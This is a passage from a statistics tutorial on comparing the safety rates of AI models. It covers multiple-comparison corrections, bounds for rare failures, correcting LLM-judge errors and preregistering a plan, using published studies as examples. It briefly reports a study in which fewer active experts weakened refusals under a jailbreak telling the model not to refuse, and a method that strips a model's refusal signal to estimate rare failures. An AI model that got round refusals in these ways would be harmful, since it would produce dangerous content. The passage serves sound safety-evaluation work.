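| Requests translated from English | +3.4 pp | 1.4 pp | 0.015 |
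| Long conversations | +2.6 pp | 1.2 pp | 0.030 |
| Model has access to tools | +1.4 pp | 1.1 pp | 0.20 |

Without a correction, B is significantly worse in three of the four settings.

### Three corrections applied to the same results

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Only the result for ten attempts meets this threshold.

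Holm's procedure starts with the same threshold but relaxes it after each significant result. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3, the third with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here 0.004 is below 0.0125 and 0.015 is below 0.0167, but 0.030 is above 0.025, so two of the four comparisons are significant.

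For four tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses more lenient thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and keeps it and all smaller ones. Since 0.030 is below 0.0375 and 0.20 is above 0.05, the evaluator keeps three.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 (kept) | 0.0125 (kept) | 0.0125 (kept) |
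| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 (kept) | 0.025 (kept) |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 (kept) |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | Not reached | 0.05 |

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false positive in the family to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. Holm always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni when only tests are needed. Bonferroni does have the advantage of simple confidence intervals.

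The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With the rate held to 5%, an evaluator who regularly reports 40 differences can expect up to two of them to be false on average. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for only some kinds of positive dependence. The procedure suits a search through many harm categories in which the evaluator will follow up each finding. It is too weak when a single false statement would matter, as in a public claim that model B is worse in a particular language.

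Researchers often report adjusted p-values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. For Holm's method, the evaluator multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The four adjusted p-values are 0.016, 0.045, 0.060 and 0.20.

### Testing in a fixed order

An evaluator who ranks the comparisons in advance can test each at the full 5% level. In this fixed-sequence method, the evaluator tests the comparisons in order and stops at the first result that is not significant. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because the evaluator can make a false positive only by wrongly finding a difference in the first comparison that has none, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

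When the comparisons are tested in the table's order, three results count as significant. If the evaluator had put tool access first, its p-value of 0.20 would have ended the sequence, and even the result with a p-value of 0.004 would not have counted. The method therefore works best when one comparison clearly matters most and the study is large enough to settle it.

Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of comparisons. The evaluator tests the secondary family only if the primary comparison succeeds. The FDA guidance covers both methods and also graphical approaches, in which the evaluator gives each comparison a share of the 5% and reassigns that share to the others if the comparison succeeds. Holm's procedure is the special case with equal shares.

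A gate makes sense for claims in B's favour. The primary result was inconclusive, so the developer should not be able to fall back on a claim that B is at least safe with tools. For evidence of harm, the same gate would be a mistake, since it would discard a warning about repeated attempts for the sole reason that the overall comparison was inconclusive. The plan for A and B could therefore say:

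The evaluator tests the four secondary comparisons for a difference in either direction, using Holm's procedure at 5%, and reports them whatever the primary verdict. If B is significantly worse in any of the four settings, A stays in service. A nonsignificant result is not evidence that B is safe in that setting. The evaluator labels every other comparison exploratory, gives its unadjusted 95% interval, and states the number of comparisons.

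### "Safe on every benchmark" and "worse on any"

Whether an evaluator needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the results combine into a claim. Suppose the developer will approve B only if it is shown to be non-inferior on all four benchmarks. If B is unacceptable on one of them, it can be approved only by wrongly passing that one, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The other three tests can only make approval harder, so the 95% intervals need no correction.

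Requiring all four tests to succeed reduces power. If B is safe and each test has a 90% chance of showing it, all four succeed only 66% of the time (0.90⁴) when the tests are independent. To bring the joint chance back to 90%, each test needs 97.4% power, which takes about 45% more prompts per benchmark. The loss is smaller if the results are positively correlated.

By contrast, the claim that B is worse on at least one benchmark needs a correction, because any of the four tests can establish it. If B is equally safe, an evaluator using ordinary two-sided tests at 5% would wrongly declare it worse on at least one benchmark about 10% of the time, and wrongly declare it better on at least one about as often. A claim that B is non-inferior on at least one benchmark also needs a correction, because a developer could otherwise obtain it by trying enough benchmarks.

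### Several candidates and simultaneous intervals

A developer may also compare several candidates with the same reference model, A. Five candidates require five comparisons, while comparing all six models with each other would take 15. If all five candidates are 2 pp worse than A, testing them without a correction is nearly as risky as giving one such model five chances to pass. A developer who plans to release whichever candidate passes therefore has to correct for all five comparisons.

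Bonferroni would extend each interval by 2.58 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Dunnett's method, designed for comparisons with a shared reference, uses only about 2.51 because it accounts for the correlation between the five differences. That correlation is roughly 0.5, since all five contain A's results. Even with the right intervals, the candidate with the lowest unsafe rate probably looks safer than it is, because it ranked first partly by luck. The developer can check by testing it on a new set of requests.

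Intervals that account for the number of comparisons are called simultaneous. If the study were repeated many times, then in at least 95% of the repetitions every interval would contain its true difference. For four comparisons, Bonferroni intervals extend 2.50 standard errors in each direction, about 27% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

| Setting | Difference | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
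|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts | +3.5 pp | +1.1 to +5.9 | +0.5 to +6.5 |
| Translated requests | +3.4 pp | +0.7 to +6.1 | −0.1 to +6.9 |
| Long conversations | +2.6 pp | +0.2 to +5.0 | −0.4 to +5.6 |
| Tool access | +1.4 pp | −0.8 to +3.6 | −1.3 to +4.1 |

The simultaneous interval for translated requests includes zero, although the difference is statistically significant under Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure has no equally simple intervals, so the plan should specify whether to base the decision on the test or the interval.

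The bootstrap can make simultaneous intervals narrower by accounting for correlation between the comparisons. In each resample, the evaluator draws one set of requests and uses it for all four settings. For each setting, the evaluator subtracts the observed difference from the resampled one and divides by the standard error, then records the largest of the four absolute values. The 95th percentile of the 10,000 recorded values replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for each standard error. It would be about 2.49 if the four differences were independent, 2.44 if every pair correlated at 0.5, and 1.96 if all four were perfectly correlated. The gain over Bonferroni is small here, but it can be large for 40 closely related categories.

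Li and Li (2026) give an example of simultaneous limits in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They tested whether a language model writes better mathematical proofs after seeing its failed attempt or the error message from the proof checker. Their single-step experiments compared various kinds of feedback with simply asking for a correct proof, in nine comparisons on one model and seven on another. The upper limits for the benefit were at most 3.6 percentage points (pp) when each comparison was taken alone, and at most 6.0 pp with a Bonferroni correction for all 16. The corrected figure is the one to quote when claiming that none of the feedback helped much.

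Li and Li also tracked success rates over as many as 64 attempts. The shaded bands around the resulting curves are pointwise, so the 95% confidence applies separately at each number of attempts. Li and Li warn that the bands are not simultaneous, so a reader who scans a curve for the first place where the band excludes zero is running many uncorrected tests.

### When one result is significant and another is not

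Suppose that a new safety filter lowers B's unsafe rate by 3.0 pp and A's by 1.6 pp, with a standard error of 1.2 pp for each reduction. The p-values are 0.012 and 0.18. It is tempting to conclude that the filter works on B but not on A, or at least that it works better on B. The evaluator can test this by subtracting one reduction from the other. The result is 1.4 pp, and if the two estimates are independent its standard error is

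√(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 pp

The p-value is about 0.41, so the study provides almost no evidence that the filter affects the two models differently.

Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. It is hard to measure because it contains the noise of both estimates. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many prompts as detecting the filter's effect on one model if the two are the same size, and about eight times as many if the interaction is half as large. When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should compute the interaction within each request and resample whole requests, which keeps the benefit of pairing.

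Sometimes the data do show an interaction. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Chen gave AI agents 40 programming tasks and compared starting work directly with making a plan first. The planning stage had no access to the problem description. Planning lowered the success rate by 23.3 pp (p about 0.00001) with a limit of 12,000 tokens per task, and by 8.3 pp (p = 0.056) with a limit of 24,000. The evidence that planning was less harmful at the larger limit is the interaction, a 15.0 pp change in the effect (95% interval 4.2 to 25.8, p = 0.013), because the two p-values alone do not show this. Zhang and colleagues ran the two limits as separate experiments, so a change in the hosted models could have contributed, but agents that started directly succeeded 59.6% of the time in both.

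The theorem-proving study has a similar contrast between two results, but it does not establish that correct error messages help more when the failed proofs are present. When the model Qwen3.6-27B was shown its failed proofs, it solved 23.6 pp more problems with the correct messages than with messages from other problems. Without the failed proofs, the advantage was 6.4 pp, with an interval of −6.4 to +19.1. The interaction was +17.3 pp, with an interval of −1.8 to +34.5, which includes zero.

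### How evaluators have drawn their families

The outcome of a correction depends on which tests the evaluator groups into a family, and no formula settles that choice. A sensible principle is that results belong in the same family if any one of them would let the evaluator make the same claim. Recent studies have grouped their tests in quite different ways.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, chose their set of comparisons before the analysis. They tested whether six models with access to tools, such as one for looking up patient records, would attempt forbidden actions. Each model ran under three system prompts, one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. Comparing the three pairs of prompts within each of the six models gave 18 planned contrasts, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. All 18 contrasts were significant before the correction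 and 16 after it. The other two had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017. Holm's procedure would have kept both, because its thresholds rise from the smallest p-value to the largest and would have been 0.025 and 0.05 for these two.

The test itself was probably a weaker part of that analysis than the correction. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that it treats repeated runs of the same scenario as independent, which makes p-values too small. When they kept only one run per scenario, 13 of the 16 contrasts remained significant across 100 random selections. The test also ignores the fact that the data come from only 42 harmful scenarios. A multiplicity correction can't fix standard errors that are too small. The main finding is still convincing because the effects are so large. For instance, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 73% of runs with the safety prompt and in 16% with the prompt that encouraged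 tool use.

They labelled their other analyses exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons. One compared requests that named a tool with requests that only described a goal. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.018) but not for any of the other five models. A Bonferroni correction for six models would raise that p-value to 0.11. The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 responds differently from the other models, which would require an interaction test.

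Li and Li registered several families of comparisons, each with its own primary comparison. One primary comparison showed a 23.6 pp advantage for correct error messages, with a p-value of 0.004 that needed no correction because the comparison was primary. They report that if they had pooled it with the other contrasts from the 64-attempt experiments on that model, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.021 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.074 with Holm. Under Holm, the choice of family therefore determines whether the result is significant, and a reader can trust the 0.004 only because Li and Li named that comparison before generating the data for it.

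Registering several families of comparisons has a drawback, because each primary comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The paper's summary of its main claims labels four contrasts as primary, two for each model. A sceptical reader could correct for all four by multiplying the p-value of 0.004 by four, which gives 0.016, so the result would still be significant.

Another of their registered families contained six tests. Showing Qwen its own failed proof lowered the share of problems solved by 9.0 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.014. This was the third smallest of the six p-values, so the Holm correction multiplied it by four, raising it to 0.055, and the result narrowly missed significance. The effect was larger on the second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and remained significant after Holm correction across that model's 15 exploratory comparisons. Together, the two results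 make it likely that the harm is real.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, declared their families of comparisons after seeing the results. They tested agents that search computer logs and measurements for the cause of a failure. Removing a fixed five-step procedure from the agent's instructions raised the number of solved cases on one system from 11 to 22 of 78 (p = 0.0248). Holm's correction tripled this p-value to 0.0744 because it was the smallest of the three p-values from comparisons of the procedure. The four families listed in their appendix do not include these three comparisons, which shows how hard it is to reconstruct a family afterwards.

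Gopal and Krishnan kept three further tests apart from the main seven because each repeated one of the seven on a subset of the same cases. This is a reasonable argument, but separating the tests changed the results. When the two families were corrected separately, two of the seven results and one of the three were significant. When all ten were corrected together, only one was. Gopal and Krishnan report this openly, along with a more serious problem. After two of their comparisons failed to reach significance on the primary measure, which counts fully solved cases, they repeated the analysis with partial credit. For one of the two, the adjusted p-value fell from 0.0605 to below 0.001. Partial credit uses more of the data, but they acknowledge choosing it after seeing the primary result, so the lower p-value is a reason to run another test but doesn't confirm a difference.

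Zhang and colleagues tested one primary contrast on its own and applied Holm's correction to two secondary ones. The primary contrast compared direct work with planning by an agent that could see the problem. With the smaller token limit, planning was about 10 pp worse, but the difference was not significant (p about 0.1). Both secondary contrasts were significant, and one showed that seeing the problem raised the success of planning by about 16 pp. Under a gatekeeping rule, the secondary contrasts would not have been tested, because the primary result was not significant. Without a gate, the primary contrast and the secondary family are each tested at 5%, so the chance of at least one false positive can approach 10%. This hardly affects the secondary findings, because their p-values were below 0.003.

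### The objection that correction hides real harms

A correction makes every test less sensitive. Suppose an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in unsafe answers about self-harm. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons reduces that chance to 62%, and a correction for 40 reduces it to 33%. A developer who wants to hide a problem could exploit this by adding irrelevant comparisons. If the developer added 36 to the original four, the p-value of 0.004 for repeated attempts would become 0.16 after correction for all 40.

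The objection holds for tests that look for harm but not for non-inferiority tests, where a correction protects users because wider intervals make it harder for B to pass. An evaluator unsure how much to correct should lean towards more correction for claims that B is safe and less for warnings that it is unsafe.

The easiest safeguard is to publish the unadjusted interval for every comparison, whether or not the difference is significant after correction. For long conversations, readers would then see an interval of +0.2 to +5.0 pp and know that B may be up to 5 pp worse there, which they couldn't learn from "not significant after correction" alone. Readers who would group the comparisons into a different family can also apply their own correction, provided the evaluator publishes every comparison.

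The evaluator can also set the error rate according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose each of the 40 comparisons has a 10% chance of involving a real harm, large enough for an ordinary test to detect it 80% of the time. Per 100 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction would cause about 4.7 more missed harms and prevent about 2.2 false alarms that B is worse. The correction would be worth using only if a false alarm were more than about twice as bad as a miss. In a first screening, a miss is probably worse, since a false alarm requires a few hundred new requests while a missed harm stays in service for months.

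A developer can therefore screen all 40 categories without correcting for multiple comparisons, then use new requests to retest the categories where B looks worse. If the two models are equally safe in every category, the screening will wrongly flag B in about one category on average, and a retest at the same threshold will confirm a given false alarm only one time in 40.

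## Rare failures and errors by the judge

The intervals in the running example rely on 136 discordant pairs and assume the judge's labels are correct. For the harms a developer worries about most, a test may produce no unsafe answers. Judge errors matter most when failures are rare, because a judge that wrongly flags a few percent of safe answers can then produce more false failures than there are real ones. Both rare failures and judge errors can make a narrow interval wrong.

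### No failures in 500 prompts

Suppose the developer commissions 500 separate requests for help with weapons, and neither A nor B gives an unsafe answer to any of them. Every bootstrap resample then contains 500 safe answers from each model, so the 95% interval for B's unsafe rate runs from 0% to 0%. This interval is too narrow, because a model that fails once in a thousand requests would produce no failures in this test about 61% of the time.

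An exact bound avoids the problem by working from the probability of the result. If B's true unsafe rate is p and the n requests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, which changes the 3 to 3.7 and the bound to 0.74%.

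The developer's margin for weapons was 0.1 pp. B's unsafe rate can't exceed A's by more than B's own rate, so B meets the margin if the upper bound on its rate is below 0.1%. That takes about 3,700 requests with no failures, far fewer than the 105,000 in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the models disagree on 1% of prompts. But if B fails on 0.05% of requests, which is half the margin, it has only a 16% chance of having no failures in 3,700 requests. A plan that allows one failure needs about 5,600 requests.

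The bound also depends on the prompts being independent. The original test set has 100 weapons prompts, which are phrasings of about a dozen requests. If neither model had failed on any of them, the bound would be 3% if the prompts were independent. If all phrasings of a request succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 12 and the bound would be 22%.

### Exact and score intervals for a paired difference

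The difference between the models is the share of prompts on which only B fails minus the share on which only A fails. It therefore can't exceed the share on which only B fails, and the evaluator can put an exact upper bound on that share. If there are no prompts among 500 on which only B fails, the bound is again 0.74 pp. This method is cautious because it doesn't subtract the share on which only A fails.

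A score interval is usually narrower when there are some failures. The evaluator tries out each possible true difference Δ and keeps those that the data do not contradict. The standard error comes from Δ, not from the observed results, so it doesn't shrink to zero when the observed differences do. With no discordant pairs, the explanation of a positive Δ that fits the data best is that only B fails, on a share Δ of the prompts, and the standard error is √(Δ(1 − Δ)/n). The interval ends where Δ is 1.96 of these standard errors:

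Δ = 1.96²/(n + 1.96²) ≈ 0.76 pp

The score interval for A and B is therefore −0.76 to +0.76 pp. Tango published this method for paired data in 1998. It is an approximation, so its coverage can fall slightly below 95%.

### From eight experts to four

An operator can speed up a mixture-of-experts model by having the router select fewer experts per token than it did in training. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested whether this weakens refusals. They sent 472 harmful requests to nine models with full and reduced numbers of experts, and a judge model called Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, which normally uses eight experts, on requests without a jailbreak:

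| Active experts | Unsafe rate | Newly unsafe / newly safe | Change, with 95% bootstrap interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27% | | | |
| 8, repeated | 1.27% | 1 / 1 | 0.00 pp | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.27% | 1 / 1 | 0.00 pp (−0.64 to +0.64) | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.54% | 8 / 2 | +1.27 pp (0.00 to +2.54) | 0.109 |

With four experts, the number of unsafe answers doubled from 6 to 12. Ten labels changed, eight of them from safe to unsafe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × 56/1,024, which is the 0.109 in the table. The score interval runs from −0.05 to +2.9 pp, and the exact upper bound is about +3.3 pp. The bootstrap interval is therefore somewhat too short at the upper end, which is the end that matters most for safety.

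The study counts a change as equivalent to zero if the 90% score interval lies within 3 pp of zero. Here the interval is about +0.2 to +2.6 pp, so a doubling of the unsafe rate would count as equivalent to zero. A margin of 3 pp is too wide for a model whose unsafe rate starts at 1.27%.

The repeated run in the table measures how much results change when the model stays the same. The model ran at temperature zero, but numerical differences in the hardware can still change an answer. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified model with the prompts in a different order, two labels changed, compared with ten when they reduced the experts to four. The reduction therefore probably affected some answers. It is unclear whether it made the model less safe overall, especially since the same reduction lowered the unsafe rate from 10.0% to 3.2% under a jailbreak that tells the model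 not to refuse.

Each of seven models was run four more times with each of three ways of presenting the requests, which gives 84 comparisons of a model with itself. The largest net change was 2.75 pp. Four comparisons had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. On another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first rerun had an unsafe rate 3.6 pp below the original run (p = 0.0005). Three more reruns also had lower rates than the original, so the original rate was probably unusually high, which one rerun would not have been enough to show.

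Reruns can also reveal changes that cancel out. When Qwen1.5-MoE used three experts instead of four on plain requests, 14 answers became unsafe and 14 became safe, so the net change was zero. But 28 labels changed, compared with 9 in a rerun.

The study's main finding rests on larger counts. With the jailbreak against refusing, the same reduction raised Qwen1.5-MoE's unsafe rate from 46.6% to 65.0%, with 101 answers newly unsafe and 14 newly safe. Most of the increase arose while the model processed the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. The proposed remedy, SafeStart, uses all experts during those steps and fewer afterwards. On 889 new requests, SafeStart was non-inferior to the original model, with a 3 pp margin, for two of the three affected models. For the third, the unsafe rate rose by 2.6 pp with an upper limit of 4.4 pp, which is above the margin, so the test did not show non-inferiority.

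### Ratios of small counts

Twelve unsafe answers against six give a ratio of 2.0, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.96 to 4.2. One label can change the ratio a lot. If the original model had given five unsafe answers, the ratio would be 2.4, and with seven it would be 1.7. The difference between the two rates would change by only 0.2 pp in either case.

The ratio is undefined when the old model, A, has no failures. Even if A has one failure, about 37% of bootstrap resamples omit it, so the ratio is undefined in those resamples. Analysts sometimes add a small constant to both counts, but the choice of constant can then determine the answer. If the new model, B, fails three times and A never does, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 7, while adding 0.1 gives 31. For rare harms, a limit on B's unsafe rate is more reliable than a relative margin.

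### Estimating rare rates from more frequent ones

Collecting thousands of answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so some researchers estimate the rate of rare failures from a less safe version of the same model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, did this for Qwen 3 4B, using a copy with its internal refusal signal removed. At each token, they mixed the two models' next-token scores. The more weight they gave to the original model, the less often the mixture complied with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as that weight increased, so they fitted a line and extended it to the unmixed original.

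For example, suppose a mixture complies 30% of the time when the original model has a weight of 0.4, and 3% of the time when the weight is 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in weight, so the line predicts a rate of 0.03% for the original model, at a weight of 1. This prediction is sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. If the measured 3% had been 2% or 4%, the prediction would have been 0.009% or 0.07%.

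To check the method, Pernice and Aranguri generated 100,000 answers to each prompt. Among prompts on which the model had not complied in 100 attempts, they tested how well the method separated those with at least one failure in 100,000 from those with none. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This shows that it ranks prompts well on one small model, but not that its predicted rates are accurate enough for a 0.1 pp margin or that an interval around them would have 95% coverage. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

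With importance sampling, the evaluator instead samples answers from the less safe model and weights each unsafe one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This does not require a straight-line relationship, but the less safe model has to be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can, and a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Pernice and Aranguri report that earlier work by Angell and colleagues found importance sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Pernice and Aranguri's own method did better in their test.

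The developer of A and B has kept A's checkpoint from before safety training and could try either method with it. To use either method on B, the developer would need a less safe version of B. If the line fits one model better than the other, the error will look like a difference in safety. Both methods estimate how often a model fails on the tested prompts, so they don't reduce the uncertainty from testing only 500 requests.

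### How judge errors change the observed rate

Suppose that A and B each give unsafe answers to 1% of requests. Among 10,000 answers from each model, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe. The judge's TPR is 90% for both models, so it correctly flags 90 unsafe answers from each. Its FPR is 1% for A and 3% for B, so it also wrongly flags 99 of A's safe answers and 297 of B's. The observed rates are therefore 1.9% for A and 3.9% for B, which match the earlier formula, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

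The judge's errors have created a difference of 2 pp between two equally safe models, as large as the developer's main margin. More than half of the answers it flagged for A and more than three quarters of those it flagged for B were safe. Adding prompts only makes this false difference look more certain. The 95% interval would be roughly +0.9 to +3.0 pp with 2,000 prompts and +1.7 to +2.3 pp with 20,000.

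When a judge has the same error rates on both models, the FPR terms mostly cancel, and the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a true increase of 2 pp appears as 1.78 pp. This makes a less safe model more likely to pass a non-inferiority test.

*SafeStart* gives a real example of a judge whose errors differ between conditions. Two annotators labelled 587 answers without knowing which condition had produced each one. For Qwen1.5-MoE under the jailbreak, the judge, Llama Guard 3, measured an increase in harmful answers of 18.4 pp, while the human labels gave 13.6 pp. With fewer experts, the model wrote more partial answers, which the judge nearly always counted as harmful but the annotators did not. False alarms rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of prompts, which accounts for the 4.8 pp gap between the two estimates. If the annotators'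 partial labels also count as harmful, the human figure is 17.0 pp, so much of the gap comes from the definition of harm. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the judge measured a significant increase of 6.6 pp, but the human labels gave 2.5 pp (p = 0.088).

The judge's error was more obvious when Qwen3-30B used only two experts. Llama Guard 3's labels showed an increase of 30.3 pp in the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, but a second judge's labels showed an increase of 1.5 pp. Of the 147 answers that Llama Guard 3 newly labelled unsafe, 67 consisted mostly of repeated phrases. The model had become nearly useless, solving 3% of a set of school mathematics problems instead of 93%.

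### Correcting the estimate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For A this gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1%, and for B it gives (3.87 − 3)/(90 − 3), also 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

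To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from each model. If the evaluator measured the rates only on A's answers and used them for B too, the corrected difference would be 1.98/0.89, or 2.2 pp, which is worse than no correction.

The correction also needs enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether language models recommend products that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had found only three missing items to measure one of the judge's error rates from, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper sensibly keeps the uncorrected rates as its main result. It also reports that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the people checking it.

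An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine three sources. If r is the observed rate from n answers, and people have labelled m_safe safe and m_unsafe unsafe answers, the squared standard error is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m_safe + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m_unsafe] / (TPR − FPR)²

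Adding test prompts shrinks only the term with n. When failures are rare, (1 − α)² is close to 1 and α² is close to zero, so the judge's errors on safe answers matter most. People should therefore label many more safe answers than unsafe ones.

The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On pairs with known labels, the judge was right about 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. Each of 10,000 resamples drew whole papers, drew new error rates consistent with those counts, and applied the correction. If the judge had been right about all 94 non-matching pairs, every draw would have given an error rate of zero for such pairs, the same flaw as in the test with no unsafe answers. Lee and colleagues avoid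 this by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each count.

### How the corrections performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals had coverage close to 95% throughout. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, their coverage for six models was between 95% and 99%, but they were 18 to 27 pp wide, too wide to settle a question about a 2 pp margin.

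They also proved that the correction still works if the share of failures differs between the human-labelled answers and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This suggests that one labelled set could be used for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse on MMLU-Pro questions, whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, with Mistral Large as the judge.

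| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8 pp) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3 pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

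In biology, the shared correction turned a moderate error into a very large one, with an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was more than 100 pp wide.

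PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. For A and B, the evaluator would calculate

human difference on the labelled prompts + λ × (judge's difference on all prompts − judge's difference on the labelled prompts)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ did best in Fiedler's tests, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true difference. The method also requires human-labelled answers that are representative of the test, which can be obtained by labelling a random sample of each model's answers.

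Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. In biology, these diagnostics clearly showed a problem with the shared correction. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a wrong result with high confidence. An evaluator can therefore use the diagnostics to reject a shared correction but not to justify one. These tests measured accuracy and used weak judges, so the errors with a good safety judge may be much smaller.

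### Using human labels when failures are rare

If people have to label answers anyway, the evaluator could ignore the judge and use only their labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge with unlimited test answers is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers must be about 85% accurate when half of all answers are unsafe, 95% when 6% are, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

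In the example with two equally safe models, suppose that people label 500 answers from each model, the judge labels 2,000 from each, and the two models fail independently.

| How the evaluator uses the human labels | Approximate 95% half-width for the difference |
|---|---|
| To correct the judge's rates | 2.3 pp |
| Alone, without the judge | 1.2 pp |
| In PPI++ | 1.1 pp |
| On every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest | 0.7 pp |

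The correction removes the false 2 pp difference, but the corrected interval is too wide to show that B is within 2 pp of A. Even with unlimited prompts, its half-width would be about 2.0 pp.

The last method works best because flagged answers are few. The judge flags about 38 of A's answers and 77 of B's, so people can read all of them and remove every false alarm, provided their labels are right. They use the remaining labels on unflagged answers, to look for failures the judge missed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a similar design. They labelled both answers to every prompt on which the judge's verdict had changed, plus samples of the other answers, and weighted each sampled answer by the number of answers it represented.

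The figure of 0.7 pp is somewhat optimistic. The judge missed only about two of A's 20 unsafe answers, and a sample of 462 from the 1,962 unflagged ones will probably contain neither. The evaluator then again has a result with zero failures, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.65% of the unflagged answers, or about 13 missed failures, compared with the 18 that the judge caught.

For A and B, where the judge flagged 120 and 136 answers, the plan could say:

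Two people label all flagged answers and 400 randomly chosen unflagged answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the judge labelled it. The evaluator weights each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents and calculates the primary difference from the human labels. Each bootstrap resample draws whole requests and repeats the weighting. If the people find no unsafe answers among a model's 400 unflagged ones, the evaluator reports the exact upper bound on missed failures and repeats the decision with that many extra failures for B and none for A. If B passes only without the extra failures, the result is inconclusive.

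## Registering the plan and judging a finished study

The evaluator's plan for comparing A and B protects the result only if nobody can quietly change it later. Researchers therefore register their plans before collecting data by depositing a dated copy where they cannot edit it. One such place is the Open Science Framework, the public website that Gringras used. Gringras calls registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

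### What the plan has to fix

An evaluator who leaves any of these choices open can change the results, and often the verdict, after seeing the data.

| Choice | In the plan for A and B | Effect of changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | A truncated answer counts as the text the user would receive | Counting it as unsafe raises the difference from +0.8 to +2.8 pp |
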